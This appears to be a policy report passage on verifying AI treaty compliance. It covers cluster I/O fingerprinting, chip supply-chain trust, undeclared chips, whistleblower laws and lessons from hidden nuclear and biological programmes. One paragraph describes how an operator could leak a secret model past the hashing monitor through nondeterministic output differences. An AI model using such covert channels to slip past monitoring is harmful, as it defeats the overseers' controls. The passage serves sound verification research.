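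A network tap is a simpler device that copies the data passing along a cable. Amodo is building a pilot that taps a rack of H200s and then repeats some of the recorded work on other chips to see whether the results match. A tap placed between racks misses any data that chips exchange within a rack, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

The most carefully worked-out proposal of this kind is *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford, April 2026). It would put a device on every line between a cluster and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, so the operator can give the hash to the verifier.

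The operator keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computing facility. The operator fails the check if the data do not produce the same hashes. Otherwise, the facility repeats the declared computation to see whether it gives the same outputs.

Random checks are powerful because the operator cannot predict them:

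chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^number of checks

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A mismatch might still result from a software fault, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

In the Oxford design, neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter, which is essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives each side its own copy of the signals. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody changed them on the way.

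Fingerprinting is meant to stop a secretly trained model from leaving the cluster, and does not directly prevent the training itself. The model could still get out, because AI models do not always give exactly the same output when they repeat a computation, and an operator could hide data in the differences. In the worst case, 200,000 chips running at full speed could leak a 1-terabyte model this way in under three days. Software that makes outputs exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published some for its own models. An operator could also keep the secret model in the cluster, use it for research there, and send out only a few short answers.

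Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the device in software, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, but other researchers have built similar equipment that can handle that speed. It is surprising that nobody has paid for a demonstration device yet, since Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to be able to build one in a few months.

### When the inspected state makes the chips

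All of these designs have to work while the operator has the chips in its own building. Under a treaty, the operator may also be working for the state that designed and manufactured the chips.

A state with its own laboratories can practise on identical equipment and attack the real system only once it has a method that works. A technician who knew of the tampering might report it, but the equipment might show no sign of it.

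A state that makes its own chips has little need to break their security. If a Chinese manufacturer installs a chip's secret key, it can keep a copy and use it to sign any statement the government wants. The signature would be valid, but other countries would have only China's word that the statement was true. If the chip were American, China would have to trust that it was not spying on its data centres.

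Taking the chips apart would not settle the matter. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper that Cankaya wrote for MIRI. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

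Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own equipment and compare results, instead of looking for a chip that both can trust. They would share only simple parts, such as optical splitters, that anyone can examine. This seems to be the most promising way around the problem, but it gives up much of what made chip controls attractive, because the verifier needs cameras or guards in the data centre, regular inspections, and control over who touches the cables. A government that refuses to admit inspectors will not accept these measures either.

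The monitoring equipment could be affordable. The working paper's target is to keep the equipment's cost below 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. For 100,000 chips at $31,000 each, 1 per cent would be $31 million.

### Chips already sold and chips made in China

Nvidia has included the nine telemetry readings in its chips since the Pascal generation of 2016, so the classifier could in principle run on almost every AI chip the company has sold since then. Protecting the readings is harder, because the A100, the H100's widely used predecessor, has no sealed area. Baker and colleagues warn that verifiers may have to replace insecure chips in order to rely on on-chip features.

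Equipment outside the chip suits old hardware better, because one tap can cover many chips. For clusters that run finished models, the working paper suggests dividing the chips into groups of a few hundred and tapping only the links between each group and the outside. With groups of 200, a site with 100,000 chips would have 500 groups, each with equipment to install and guard. Lucid considers the number of devices and checking that they are installed correctly the hardest parts of scaling up.

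Chinese chips are a bigger problem for the telemetry method. The study tested only Nvidia hardware, and its good results on unfamiliar Nvidia models are weak evidence that the method would work on a Huawei chip, whose design and counters are different. A verifier would need many labelled examples from Chinese chips, and China would have to supply them or let someone collect them. The United States also cannot order Huawei to add attestation or a licence lock, though it could order Nvidia to.

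Taps depend less on who made the chip, since they record what passes along the cables. But the verifier must still be able to repeat the computation, and different chips round numbers slightly differently. Cankaya argues that an ordinary computer can imitate the original chip exactly if the operator records how the chip ordered its calculations. He has demonstrated this for a small model, which is encouraging, but much work remains to do it for the giant models a treaty would cover.

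### Chips that nobody enrolled

Each of these controls depends on a list of known chips. To check a signature, a verifier needs to know that the chip exists and which key belongs to it. A tap records only the cables it is attached to, and a guard processor reports only on the chip beside it. The verifier can notice when a listed chip stops replying, but its records contain no sign of a chip that was never listed.

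Better cryptography cannot reveal undeclared chips, because valid signatures prove something only about the chips that produced them, not whether there are others elsewhere. Lucid and Cankaya et al. both explicitly exclude undeclared chips from what their systems can verify.

Even if every leading AI chip that Epoch AI could trace to an owner were enrolled and reported honestly, the other 4.5 million would remain outside the system. If 100,000 of those, about one in 45, performed like H100s, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations without triggering an alarm.

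A licence lock offers partial protection, because a chip locked at the factory is useless until someone enrols it or breaks the lock. But the verifier still gets no report that an unenrolled chip exists, and chips that left the factory without a lock work without being enrolled.

Enrolment therefore has to begin where the chips are made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes monitoring the factories and tracking each chip from then on. That is feasible at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which has many reasons to cooperate with Washington. For chips made in China, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and would have to verify that the chips a factory writes off as faulty are destroyed.

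## Reward and protection programmes for insiders who report

The people who bought a chip, installed it or wrote software for it know that it exists, even if nobody enrolled it and cryptography therefore cannot reveal it. A reporting programme is meant to make it safe and worthwhile for them to tell a verifier. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes unusually ready for use because they have many precedents and need no new hardware. The researchers are less sure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

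### From a suspicion to a case

An insider first has to recognise that something is wrong. This is harder with AI training than with theft, because the work looks the same whether or not it is permitted. An electrician who wires a hall for AI chips may not know whether the owner has declared it. An engineer may know what the chips are computing but assume that the company's lawyers have approved it.

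The insider then needs a channel, such as a website or an office, to someone who can act. Some programmes accept anonymous tips through a lawyer, who knows the insider's name but passes on only the information. Officials can send questions back through the lawyer, which they can't do with an unsigned letter.

Protection usually means a law that forbids employers to punish people for reporting. An employee fired for reporting can sue to get the job and lost wages back. This helps only after the firing, and other companies may still hesitate to hire the person, so some programmes also pay a reward.

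Finally, officials have to check the tip by looking for documents, payments or witnesses that should exist if it is true. A tip that names a building and a date is much easier to check than one that only accuses a company of cheating.

### The SEC's results

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs the best-measured programme of this kind. Under a 2010 law, it pays people who volunteer original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. The awards come from a fund financed by violators' penalties, not directly by taxpayers.

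The 2025 figures below come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The 2024 figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and from Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Fiscal years end in September.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All tips | about 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
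| Tips from everyone else | under 11,000 | about 15,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Total awards | over $255 million | over $60 million |
| Average award | $5.4 million | $1.3 million |

Two people sent nearly half of the tips the SEC received in 2025. Excluding theirs, the SEC made about one award for every 310 tips. This ratio is rough, because awards often come years after the tip and a useful tip may lead to a penalty too small to qualify for an award. Still, anyone running such a programme should expect to read many reports for each one that leads to a large case.

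The awards also give an idea of how much the useful tips were worth. The SEC awarded roughly $600 million in 2023, and an award can be at most 30 per cent of the penalty, so Baker and colleagues calculate that whistleblowers contributed to at least $2 billion in penalties. The SEC might have won some of that money without them. In one case from 2025, a tip caused the SEC to open its investigation, but in another the whistleblower helped with an existing investigation by explaining complicated transactions and identifying witnesses.

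These figures cannot show how many people would have reported without a reward. Recent changes at the SEC may help test this. Total awards fell by three quarters between 2024 and 2025, while tips from everyone except the two prolific senders rose by more than a third. However, people who reported in 2025 may still have been thinking of the huge awards of earlier years.

Insiders now have less reason to hope for an SEC award. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). By August the average award was at a record low (Wang 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). If good tips become scarcer over the next few years, that will be some evidence that the money motivated people to report.

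The SEC's treatment of accomplices is also relevant to AI, because the people who know most about a secret project are usually working on it. In 2025 the SEC paid four whistleblowers reduced awards because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It reduced eight other awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report.

### Rewards for tips about smuggled chips

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would apply the same formula to export controls, with awards of 10 to 30 per cent of the fine collected. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), but the bill still needs a full House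 vote. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would set up a secure website for tips within 120 days and accept anonymous reports, including through a lawyer. It would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. To receive an award, a whistleblower would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury. The department could also ban people who repeatedly sent reports that were not credible.

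Foreigners could claim awards too. This is probably the bill's most useful feature, since so much of the trade runs through Southeast Asia, and a warehouse manager in Malaysia could earn far more from a tip than in a whole career. The bill's protection against retaliation would help that manager less, because it lets employees sue in American courts, which may have little power over a Malaysian employer.

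The award depends on the government collecting a fine, and a shell company may have no money left by the time anyone fines it. One SEC whistleblower received nothing in 2025 for this reason, despite greatly advancing an investigation. Under the bill, the programme should also reward information that leads to the forfeiture of goods, but the bill's formula for awards mentions only fines. Congress should fix this, because seized chips may be the only thing of value that a smuggler leaves behind.

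The bill also usually requires people who learn of a breach through compliance or audit work to report it inside the company and then wait 120 days before they can claim an award. It waives this requirement if they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation. Such people were the first to become suspicious in the Supermicro case. The waiting period is meant to give an honest company time to correct itself, but the servers that went to China in that case could have finished a large training run in less than 120 days.

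### Protection for staff of AI companies

The federal AI whistleblower bill concerns people who work on the models themselves. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the trouble they have had speaking freely. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

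The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in May 2025 and still pending in August 2026, would partly close that gap. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) at the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports the bill, it would cover employees, former employees and independent contractors. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, if they reasonably believed it had occurred or existed. They could go to a superior, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress, and a confidentiality agreement could not take away that right.

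An employee punished for reporting could get the job back with twice the lost pay. The employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, which matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company denies any connection, and outsiders have no good way to check. Gitau and colleagues suggest presuming retaliation whenever an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

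They also list gaps in the bill. It does not mention shares, although someone in Kokotajlo's position could lose far more in shares than in wages. It would not stop an employer from using an employee's visa as a threat. It would protect someone who reports a danger only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond", which gives the company an obvious defence. It would also leave out people who test a company's models but work for someone else. This last gap is about to matter more, because a White House task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

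Protection could also come as part of a larger law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a House draft from June 2026, has a section against retaliation.

### Whether these laws would cover a hidden training run

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The largest companies must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a website where people can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act. Legal protection against retaliation was due to follow in August 2026.

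| Law or channel | Status | Would it cover a report of a hidden training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Passed the Senate in May 2026 | Only if someone broke export rules to get the chips |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in August 2026 | Yes, if the run broke a federal law or posed a substantial and specific danger |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only for risk staff, and only if the run posed a catastrophic danger or broke the act |
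| EU AI Office channel | Open | Yes, if the AI Act obliged the developer to report the model |

The main difficulty in the United States is that Congress has not limited training runs, so a secret one may break no law. An engineer who reported it would have to argue that it was dangerous, and might well be unable to judge whether it was. SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not make them declare each run. The EU comes closest to requiring this, because a developer must notify the authorities when a model passes 10^25 operations. But the rule applies to companies that put their models on the European market, so a government that trained a model for its own use would not have to notify them.

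If a treaty limited training, each country could make secret training runs a crime, and the American bill would then protect people who reported them. But an American engineer would still be reporting to American officials, who might be the wrong people to tell if the government itself were behind the run.

### How many people know

Baker and colleagues counted the names that three AI developers listed as contributors to their models.

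| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies did not define a contributor in the same way, so the table doesn't show that Gemini took four times as many people as GPT-4. The lists also leave out many people who could expose a hidden site. OpenAI's list omits the Microsoft staff who designed and managed the computers that trained GPT-4. None of the lists is likely to include the workers who built and maintained the data centres or the suppliers who delivered the chips and power equipment. Finance and procurement staff would also see unusual payments. These people may not know anything about AI, but they know that a building exists and roughly how much equipment went into it.

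Breaking the security of verification equipment would involve even more people. According to someone with industry experience, a manufacturer that secretly altered a chip's design would normally need several layers of approval and would have to get the change past its own testers. Few people also have the skills to attack chips. One academic put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students, and another put Europe's at 200 or more. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might be able to identify most of the leading ones and offer each a chance to report.

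Simple arithmetic shows why these numbers matter. If each person who knows of a breach has the same small chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^number of people

| People who know | If each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 85 | 57 per cent | 8 per cent |
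| 287 | 94 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 1,254 | over 99.9 per cent | 71 per cent |

People do not decide independently whether to report. A state that vets its staff and threatens their families lowers the chance of reporting for everyone at once, and colleagues who trust one another may all stay silent. Many contributors would also not know that the run was forbidden. The table is therefore more useful as a guide to what a verifier should try to change than as a forecast. Raising each person's chance of reporting from 0.1 to 1 per cent makes a report very likely among 287 people, but it remains unlikely among 20.

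### Regular meetings with a rival's staff

An appendix by Baker and colleagues describes how a programme might work between rival states. A state may watch its engineers on camera and tamper with their computers, so encrypting messages is little help when the state can read them on the engineer's own screen. The inspected party would therefore have to send relevant employees, at regular intervals, to a building near their workplace that the verifier had secured.

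Everyone would go, and every visit would last the same amount of time. A camera outside the door would therefore record hundreds of employees entering and leaving, but would not show which of them had reported anything.

During the visit, employees would see the parts of their employer's declarations that concerned their own work. This can turn an employee who suspects nothing into a witness. For example, a technician who installed 400 racks of chips in a hall would know that a declaration listing 250 was wrong, even if they had never heard of the forbidden training run.

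The declarations contain secrets, so the employer would load them onto a computer in a supervised room. Representatives of the employer and the verifier would watch the employee, but neither could see the screen or the keyboard. This would assure the employer that the verifier was not copying the declarations, and the verifier that the employer could not see how the employee reacted to them. The verifier could take only a hash of the declarations, to check that they matched the ones the employer had given to the inspectors.

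An employer might also send only trusted staff, or actors. The verifier could compare the staff list with scientific publications and social media, ask visitors questions that someone in their job should be able to answer, and check whether the number of staff was normal for such work. Any of the actors could also expose the deception.

The interviewers' workload would depend mostly on how many people had to attend. If 1,254 people each came for half an hour twice a year, the visits would take 1,254 hours, which is less than one interviewer's working year. TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees, so the same schedule would take about 100,000 hours a year at each company, which is full-time work for nearly 60 interviewers. A treaty organisation could pay for that, but the companies would dislike the disruption. Baker and colleagues suggest inviting mainly the most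 relevant staff and letting people who aren't closely watched report anonymously online.

### Small teams, loyalty and punishment

Baker and colleagues admit that the design could fail if a state divided the work so that few people understood it and chose those few for their loyalty. The researchers could all lie in their interviews, and technicians at a secret site would never appear on a list of staff to invite.

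It is easier to guess who would have to know about a hidden data centre when its location is more unusual. For example, a state could build one underwater to hide it from satellites, but it might then have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work. A verifier could offer employees of such companies a reward in advance for reporting the project.

Reporting on a state that punishes disclosure takes a lot of courage. Baker and colleagues suggest offering asylum as well as money, and defectors from weapons programmes have accepted similar risks. But asylum does little for relatives left behind, and inspecting sites equally cannot protect someone whose information identifies them. If only three engineers knew about a hidden hall and inspectors went straight to it, the state would have three suspects. The verifier would have to find another reason to visit or inspect several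 other sites first, and either would take time.

Loyalty may be the greater obstacle. Unlike SEC whistleblowers, who report a company to their own government, engineers under a treaty would be reporting their own government to foreigners. Many people would regard that as treason, and the courts might too, unless the treaty required each country to make such reports legal. Baker and colleagues hope that public statements by political leaders would make reporting respectable, but a state planning to cheat could make those statements and quietly tell its staff to ignore them.

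AI researchers may be easier to persuade than most. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) notes that many potential informants have mixed feelings about their work and that some care more about the dangers of AI than about which country leads. Mulligan is a former CIA officer writing in the agency's journal, though the views are his own. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk $2 million suggests that Mulligan is right about some people. It is harder to know whether a cautious engineer in Beijing would take a much greater risk.

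A percentage reward would not work here either, because nobody can fine a state and pay out a share of the fine. The verifier would have to offer fixed sums from its own budget.

### False tips and real secrets

A reward gives people a reason to make things up. The simplest protection is to pay only for information that someone else can confirm, as Baker and colleagues recommend. This removes most of the profit from lying, but the verifier still has to spend time checking false tips. A rival state might send such tips to waste the verifier's time, or to get inspectors into a laboratory it wants to learn about.

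AI makes it easier to fabricate reports. In the past, few people could invent a convincing job, keep the story consistent for months and forge documents to support it. Mulligan warns that a language model can now help with all of this, and that someone with a plausible job title who wants extra income could use one to pose as a valuable source. An anonymous website would be especially vulnerable to this. The supervised visits are safer because the verifier knows who is speaking, although a genuine employee can also lie.

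Mulligan cites a model that distinguished liars from truthful people with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, and he expects it to do worse in practice. Even at that accuracy, it would flag more honest people than liars if liars were rare, for the same reason that most alarms about hidden training would be false. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

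Honest employees can be mistaken too. Someone may see more chips than the declaration lists without knowing that the extra ones are spares or belong to another company. An inspector can usually settle such questions quickly by checking the records, so these mistakes do little harm as long as nobody announces a violation first.

Companies will worry more about losing legitimate secrets, because an engineer who can report a forbidden training run could also describe a new training method that would be valuable to a rival. In the design by Baker and colleagues, both sides agree beforehand on what an employee may disclose and what the verifier may ask. Employees could describe a suspected breach and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. They could also tell their employer if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets. These limits would stop large leaks, but no rule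 can entirely prevent an engineer from passing on a valuable idea that takes only a few words to explain.

### When AI does the work

The contributor counts come from 2023 and 2024, when people still did most of the engineering. As AI takes over more of this work, a violator needs fewer people who might report the violation. Baker and colleagues expect that violators will still need some people, including managers, overseers and the workers who build and maintain data centres. If so, a verifier should focus more on builders and suppliers, who are now the least likely to have heard of a reporting programme.

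They also raise the possibility of "AI whistleblowers", automated engineers that developers would have to train to refuse forbidden work and report it. Anyone who removed this behaviour would know about the violation, but a handful of people might be enough to remove it, and a state could choose them carefully.

Mulligan argues that human sources will nevertheless become more valuable, for three reasons. First, AI will make satellite images and other technical intelligence cheap for everyone, so human sources will provide more of a country's advantage over its rivals. Second, AI will produce huge numbers of convincing fakes. If a state generated ten false phone calls for every real one, an informant could say which were real. Third, if people can no longer trust electronic messages, old methods such as leaving a package in an agreed place will still work.

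The argument about fakes is the most relevant to verification. A state that forged its records and the readings from its chips would still struggle to deceive the technicians who worked in the building. The point about advantage matters less, because a treaty verifier only needs to know whether the other side is cheating and loses nothing if everyone else knows too.

AI also makes secret meetings more dangerous. Cameras already record people's movements, and Mulligan expects software to flag suspicious ones automatically and small drones to follow known intelligence officers around the clock. This favours the official visits, which nobody has to hide.

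Mulligan concedes that human intelligence as a whole loses value if fewer people have access to secrets. If automation reduced the number of people who knew about a forbidden run from 287 to 30, and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, a verifier's chance of hearing from at least one of them would fall from 94 per cent to 26 per cent.

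## Secret nuclear and biological weapons sites, and what revealed them

Those percentages depend on a guess about how likely each person is to report a secret AI project, which nobody has measured. The closest evidence comes from states that hid large weapons programmes. Five cases offer enough detail to compare: Iraq's attempt to enrich uranium before 1991, the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, its enrichment plant at Fordow, and Syria's reactor at Al Kibar.

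A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or enriched uranium, which contains a much higher share of the rare explosive kind of uranium than natural uranium does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty keep such material out of weapons. Iraq, Iran and Syria were all members. But the IAEA's original system covered only the sites that a state declared, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* by Baker (2023), who was later the lead author on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One explanation is that the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find the rest.

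### Iraq's calutrons

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these visits covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq had been secretly working on enrichment at Tuwaitha and elsewhere since about 1982.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium used calutrons, machines in which huge magnets bend a beam of uranium so that the lighter atoms separate from the heavier ones. The United States had used them for its first atomic bombs, then abandoned them as slow and inefficient. American analysts therefore discounted the idea that Iraq would build any, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. But the physicist André Gsponer recalls learning in 1979 that Iraq was interested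 in an industrial calutron plant.

The first inspectors to arrive after the war, in May 1991, found that the Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings and apparently wrecked some of them further after the bombing. At Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an enormous electrical supply and many identical distribution cabinets. These did not fit the declared use, but the inspectors could not tell what the site was really for.

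An Iraqi engineer who defected after the war revealed the calutrons. Reconnaissance photographs also showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors left. The discs turned out to be calutron magnets. When inspectors went to a military camp to see the magnets, Iraq refused them entry for three days and moved the magnets. The inspectors arrived at the next camp without notice. While the guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

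On 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. It still called the programme "peaceful", according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry.

The defector, the photographs and the inspectors each supplied something the others lacked. But they succeeded only after Iraq had lost a war and the UN Security Council had given the inspectors extraordinary powers. Iraq had kept the secret for about nine years before the war.

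### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, at about the time it joined a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. Biopreparat posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, later estimated that it had more than 30,000 staff and about 40 sites.

American satellites photographed Soviet biological sites in the 1970s, but a plant that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. An accident provided better evidence. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat, and Western scientists argued about this for over a decade. In 1992 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues were finally able to visit, and they showed that most victims had been in a narrow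 strip downwind of the laboratory. (The laboratory belonged to the army and not to Biopreparat.)

Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything and restricted what they could see, so the visitors left with strong suspicions but no proof. In 1992 Alibek defected too, and President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed.

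So an organisation of roughly 30,000 people produced one decisive defector in about 15 years. That implies a chance per person of 1 in 30,000, thirty times lower than the lower of the two rates considered earlier for AI projects. If 287 people knew of a forbidden training run and each had that chance of reporting it, a verifier would hear from one of them about 1 per cent of the time. The estimate is very rough, since it rests on a single event and most of the staff probably knew little and could not travel. Still, it suggests that a big secret will not necessarily leak. The reporting programmes now under discussion would have to achieve a much higher reporting rate than this.

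### Natanz and Fordow

Iran began building an enrichment plant near Natanz around 2000. Its underground halls had room for about 50,000 centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium by weight. In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named the site at a press conference, and many accounts credit the group with discovering it.

The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis argues in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007) that the exiles did not discover the site, relying on a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. According to Hibbs, American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, because of satellite images and Iran's purchases. In mid-2002, a few weeks before the press conference, the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates. The exiles also misidentified the site as a plant for producing nuclear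 fuel. In December, a Washington research institute that had studied commercial satellite images was the first to say publicly that it was a centrifuge plant.

Hibbs's sources were unnamed officials, and American officials had a motive to deny that exiles had found Natanz before they did. But the head of the IAEA confirmed the timing of the briefing, according to Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), so the American government probably knew first.

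It is less clear how the Americans knew. Lewis also cites a claim that in the 1990s they recruited a member of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which supplied Iran with centrifuge technology. If this is true, an informant may have told analysts what to look for before the satellites photographed anything.

The exiles' announcement still mattered because it gave people without security clearances somewhere to look. In FDD's *The Iran Breakdown* (2025), an analyst recalls that it let independent researchers quickly find a second site, at Arak.

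IAEA inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003. Their samples later showed traces of highly enriched uranium, which Iran blamed on second-hand parts from abroad. The IAEA eventually found that the evidence largely supported this explanation, so even physical traces can be misleading about who produced them.

Fordow was smaller and better hidden. Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran says construction started in 2007, but the IAEA has satellite images of construction from 2006 and earlier. Such images show tunnel entrances but not what the tunnels are for. Western governments have said they watched the site for several years using several kinds of intelligence, but they have not explained what first drew their attention to it.

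On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the site. The United States, Britain and France announced it four days later. Baker notes that Iran reportedly wrote only because it had found out that Western intelligence knew about the site. When inspectors arrived in October, Iran had not yet installed any centrifuges. This is the clearest case of timely detection among the five.

### Al Kibar

Syria's reactor is the best example of how satellite images and human intelligence depend on each other. From 2001, American agencies had information about contacts between North Korean nuclear staff and senior Syrians, according to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). By 2003 they thought the contacts were probably nuclear-related, and in 2005 they learned of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region. They then searched images of the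 region and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

The images did not reveal the building's purpose. Syria had built it in a canyon and added thin walls and a false roof that hid its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts could see no large power supply, ventilation or cooling system. Pipes carried the cooling water from the river to an underground tank. Older images were little help because the only good one was taken after the exterior was finished. A verifier would face the same problem with a data centre after the roof is on.

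In the spring of 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. Analysts compared them with the satellite images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. The photographs showed a reactor vessel, with tubes for control rods arranged as they were at Yongbyon.

The briefing did not explain where the photographs came from. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad’s nuclear secrets* (2026) relays a report that Israeli agents copied them in March 2007 from the computer of Syria's top nuclear official while he attended an IAEA meeting in Vienna. In another account, agents broke into a Syrian official's laptop in London in July, but that would be too late, because Israel already had the photographs in March. Amos Yadlin, then the head of Israeli military intelligence, says Israel knew only "5 or 6 out of 100" in 2006.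 He credits "an operation with a Syrian scientist", without saying whether the scientist cooperated.

To prevent leaks, Syria told technicians only what their tasks required and used motorcycle couriers to carry the most sensitive messages on paper in sealed envelopes. There is no public evidence that any of these people volunteered information. The secrecy failed because someone apparently kept photographs on a computer and took it abroad.

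Israel thought Syria's reactor was about two months from starting up, and bombed it on 6 September 2007. Syria then demolished the ruins, partly at night and under tarpaulins, but the demolition exposed the reinforced concrete around the reactor to satellites. President Assad said the building had been "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

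Inspectors took samples in 2008 and found uranium particles, which Syria attributed to Israeli munitions. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. It could confirm this only in September 2026, after Assad had fallen and a new government had let inspectors in, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

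### Curveball

Human sources can also raise a false alarm. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, Rafid al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries. The Germans passed his reports to the United States, where he was code-named Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Searchers later found no such laboratories, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had lied.

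If the laboratories kept moving, as the story claimed, that would explain why satellites had found no biological weapons plants. Analysts also remembered that they had missed the calutrons in 1991, which made them more willing to believe that Iraq was hiding something.

Al-Janabi had described lorries driving in and out of a particular building, which was easy to check against satellite images. The images showed a wall across the lorries' path, but analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up to deceive them. No CIA officer questioned al-Janabi in person until 2004, a year after the invasion.

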